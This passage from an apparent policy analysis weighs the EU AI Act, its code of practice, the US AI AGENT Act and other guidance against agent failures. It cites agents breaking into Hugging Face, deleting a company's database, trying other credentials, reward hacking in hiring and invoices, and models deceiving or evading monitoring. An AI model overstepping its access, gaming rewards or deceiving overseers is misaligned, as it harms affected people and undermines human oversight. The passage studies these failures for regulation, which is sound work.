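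The Omnibus made some progress on this. If a company changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the company becomes its provider, and the original provider has to help. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, this help includes technical access for testing and information about the system's known limitations and failure modes. A developer that knew its agent tried other credentials after an access error would therefore have to disclose that. But the duty applies only when the system becomes high-risk, and the original provider can avoid it by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk uses. Developers of general-purpose models have a wider duty to give the companies that build on them a "good understanding" of the models' capabilities and limitations, but Gardhouse and colleagues find it unclear what this duty requires.

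Deployers have lighter duties, although they choose an agent's tools and permissions. They must assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, keep logs, monitor the system and suspend it if a risk appears. Gardhouse and colleagues say that the Act requires providers to design oversight measures but doesn't clearly require deployers to implement them. This gap may be narrower than it sounds, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and a careful provider can include the measures in them. The suppliers of an agent's tools often fall outside the Act's main categories. Railway, whose interface immediately carried out the deletion at PocketOS, had developed neither the model nor the agent.

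### Whether the risk-management duties are broad enough

Defenders of the Act can argue that it doesn't need to name every failure. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify, manage and keep reviewing risks throughout the system's life. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that this could catch failures that the Act's requirements for accuracy and consistency miss.

A recruitment agent whose training score depends on how quickly it fills vacancies may learn to reject applicants whose foreign qualifications take longer to check. This is reward hacking, and it threatens the applicants' right to equal treatment, so Article 9 would require the provider to look for it even though the article doesn't mention reward hacking by name.

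Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore doubt that it covers harm from unanticipated behaviour that emerges in use. This limit is less serious than it would have been in 2021, because providers can now anticipate that an agent may misuse a credential, and restricting its access is a design measure. However, Article 9 applies only to high-risk agents, which excludes the invoice agent. It also concerns health, safety and fundamental rights, which the loss of a company's database may not affect.

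The accuracy requirement can even make reward hacking harder to detect. Providers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions for use. In the earlier example of an exploit spreading through training, a provider using the flawed test could honestly report a 94% pass rate for a model that solved almost none of its tasks.

The Act also requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system, for example with a stop button. This would help against an agent that slowly works through a list of invoices, but it probably would not have helped PocketOS, where a single command deleted the data in nine seconds.

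### Loss of control in the code of practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their developers can comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. By mid-2026, 24 developers had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must meet the Act's requirements another way.

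The code requires signatories to assess four risks for every such model: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the code lists deception as one possible source. Developers must test the model with tools, as part of an agent, look for unexpected behaviour, and try to prevent the model from deceiving them during the tests. Unlike most of the Act, the code requires developers to study how the model behaves, whatever the product's stated purpose.

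Ordinary reward hacking receives less attention. An agent that closes unpaid invoices may cost thousands of suppliers a little money without creating a systemic risk. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code's mitigation measures are better suited to isolated harmful actions than to an agent that gradually adopts a bad strategy. They also find that the code contains little on oversight of agents, such as emergency stops.

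Another part of the code could have helped OpenAI in June. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment that requires developers to assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people who do these jobs need enough resources, including access to information. At OpenAI, one team had seen the agents' message board in May, but the people who led the response to the June alert didn't know about it.

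OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code before their agents entered other organisations' computers, so signing it didn't prevent the intrusions. But the Commission couldn't yet enforce the rules. Its powers to demand access to models began on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. These incidents are therefore weak evidence about how the code will work once it is enforced.

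The Commission is now investigating both companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the attack. But developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks that may stem from "the development" of those models, and must notify the Commission when they expect a model in training to reach the systemic-risk threshold. It is easier to argue that the Act covers testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, than testing of a model it never sold.

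According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked both companies in November for more detail on how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter to EU leaders warns that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them. If the Commission asked what a developer had rewarded in training, it would find the developer's summary hard to verify without access to the training runs.

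### The AI AGENT Act

The main American proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026), known as the AI AGENT Act. It is mostly a competition and consumer protection bill that would let people use an agent of their choice on large online platforms. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft in June and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion.

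The U.S. Senate's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) covers a "custodial user agent", software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Because this definition doesn't depend on autonomy, it avoids arguments about whether a system has goals. But it does require good behaviour, so a provider could argue that an agent with unlimited access falls outside it. The provider would still have a reason to comply, because an agent outside the definition couldn't use the special interface that platforms must provide.

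The draft would require agents to do the following:

- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and protect users' data;
- avoid foreseeable harm to the user and follow the user's directions and "reasonable expectations";
- keep real-time records of their actions and show them to the user on request;
- pass their authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific and revocable permission.

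Users couldn't waive these protections. Providers would have to register with the FTC and take reasonable measures to ensure that their agents comply. When setting fines, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation, so a fault shared by thousands of copies of an agent would lead to large fines.

The duty to follow reasonable expectations could cover reward hacking, because it refers to what the user wanted rather than to a written specification. A shopping agent that "finds the lowest price" by ordering a broken phone would breach it even if the user forgot to exclude broken phones, though the user would still have to notice. Goodman (2026) points out in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that reliable records of why an agent acted aren't available today, and that an honest misreading of the user's wishes may be hard to tell from favouritism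 towards the provider. Goodman doesn't think this defeats the bill, because a legal requirement can push companies to develop better methods if the government supports the work.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill doesn't settle when an agent's actions bind the user, or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than expected, the user, the hotel, the platform and the provider could each argue that someone else should pay. Prompt injection creates the same problem. The draft bill leaves some of this to a working group of agencies, which would propose ways to prevent fraud, misuse and mistakes from harming businesses and government.

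The firm also notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. Perplexity's shopping assistant worked this way in the dispute with Amazon. The bill also wouldn't have covered the best-known incidents of 2026, because it applies only to platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, and to agents that act for those platforms' users. OpenAI's agents weren't acting for a Hugging Face user, and PocketOS lost its data through a cloud service for developers.

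A companion bill, the Secure AI Development Act, comes closer to addressing those failures. It would require secure testing of advanced models before deployment and create a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents. Neither bill has become law.

### Guidance from Singapore and NIST

Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before using it, require human approval at important points, test the agent, and train the people who work with it. Most of this is ordinary security practice, written so that a manager can follow it. If PocketOS had adopted the framework, it would probably have kept its live database away from a coding agent. But following the advice wouldn't lead a company to ask what behaviour the developer rewarded when training the model.

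The general AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, is also voluntary and relies heavily on testing. Osmond and Jego argue that testing doesn't work for agents, because testers can't check an unpredictable series of actions against a known answer. But testers can count harmful outcomes over many runs, even if the agent takes a different route each time. Evaluation awareness, where an agent recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result, is a harder problem.

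NIST's newer work on agents focuses on security, identity and ways for agents to work with other systems. The draft AI AGENT Act would give NIST 180 days to identify or write standards for credentials that users can limit and withdraw, and for records that others can audit. NIST standards don't bind companies by themselves, but a contract can require them, and a court may treat them as evidence of reasonable care.

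### Rules about permissions and rules about training

The table shows which steps in the test of capture (look, notice, answer, correct) each instrument would lead someone to take.

| Instrument and whom it binds | Reward hacking | Deceptive behaviour | Emergent tool misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties: providers and deployers, from December 2027 | Look and correct, if it threatens health, safety or rights | The same, and logs may help people notice | The same, but most coding and invoice agents fall outside |
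| EU code of practice: developers that signed | Look, if it could contribute to a systemic risk | Look, including for deception during tests | Look, report serious incidents and investigate the cause |
| AI AGENT Act: nobody yet | Answer, if it defies the user's reasonable expectations | Answer, and notice if the records reveal it | Notice and answer, on large platforms |
| Singapore's framework and NIST guidance: nobody | Look, through testing | Look, if the tests cover it | Look, and limit the damage |

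Most of the agent-specific provisions in these instruments concern permission and identity. Such rules could stop an agent from using a password, or show whose agent used it. They don't address the model's tendency to search for passwords, which persists when the same model is used for another task. The code of practice comes closest to examining that tendency, but it calls for developers to test the finished model and doesn't clearly require anyone to read the training runs that earned high scores.

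Such a requirement needn't be expensive. In the *Countdown-Code* experiment, about 1.2% of the examples that passed the quality check were hacks. A reviewer who reads *n* of the passing examples at random will find at least one hack with probability

$$1 - 0.988^{n}$$

This reaches 95% with about 250 of the more than 15,000 examples. A regulator could require developers to review a sample like this for each type of training task and fix the scorer when they find a hack. At OpenAI, reading successful runs might have revealed the rewarded break-ins before they influenced the model that later attacked Hugging Face.

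The review would miss rarer hacks and those the reviewer doesn't recognise. It also wouldn't detect a reward-seeking model whose grader happens to reward good work. To detect such a model, developers would need something like Højmark and colleagues' method, which changes what the model believes about its grader. The method is too new and its results too mixed for a legislature to require it by name, but a rule could require developers to use the best available test and publish the result.

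The bookkeeper's company can do much the same under a technology-neutral rule, since auditors already check samples of approved payments, whoever approved them. But a rule for the developer would have to refer to training, because most other software has no close equivalent to reinforcement learning.

### Reporting incidents

The choice between specific and neutral law matters least for the duty to report. Suppose an agent misuses a credential once in 10,000 tasks. A company that gives it 1,000 tasks a year has only about a 10% chance of seeing this in any given year. If 100 such companies report to one office, the office can expect about ten cases a year, enough to recognise a pattern. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly suggest pooling the information that companies must already provide under the AI Act.

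The Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and models with systemic risk. A company needs to establish a causal link to the AI, which is difficult when the model, the tools and the settings all contributed. For AI systems, the definition of a serious incident covers harms such as death, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, so it leaves out most near misses. Providers of high-risk systems must investigate an incident, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific duty to report the results. The code of practice requires more from the developers of the most capable models.

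In October 2026, the US presidential task force went further and called on the whole industry to report incidents immediately and fix them. But its announcement could not create a penalty by itself, so the government would need a statute or an enforceable agreement to punish a company that stayed silent.

Under EU data protection law, a company that suffers a breach of personal data normally has to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, whether a clerk, a thief or an agent caused it. This duty covers the misdirected customer file without mentioning AI. A legislature could also require anyone whose software enters another organisation's computers without permission to tell that organisation within the same period.

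That rule would probably have made little difference to Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't at first suspect its own agents. Hugging Face would have been warned earlier only if someone had reported the alert of 27 June. A neutral law could require companies to report serious internal security failures, and that alert would arguably qualify. A neutral rule is harder to write for a model that hides its actions from its developer without breaking into anyone's computer.

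California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, addresses some of those cases directly. Developers of the largest models must report a model that uses deception to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An invoice agent's false report to a bookkeeper would fall far below that threshold, but deception that meets it must be reported even if no one has been hurt.

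Reporting deadlines usually start when a company becomes aware of an incident. Anthropic took 81 days to call the police about the false tip, and a 72-hour deadline could have shortened only the part of that delay that came after the company discovered the tip.
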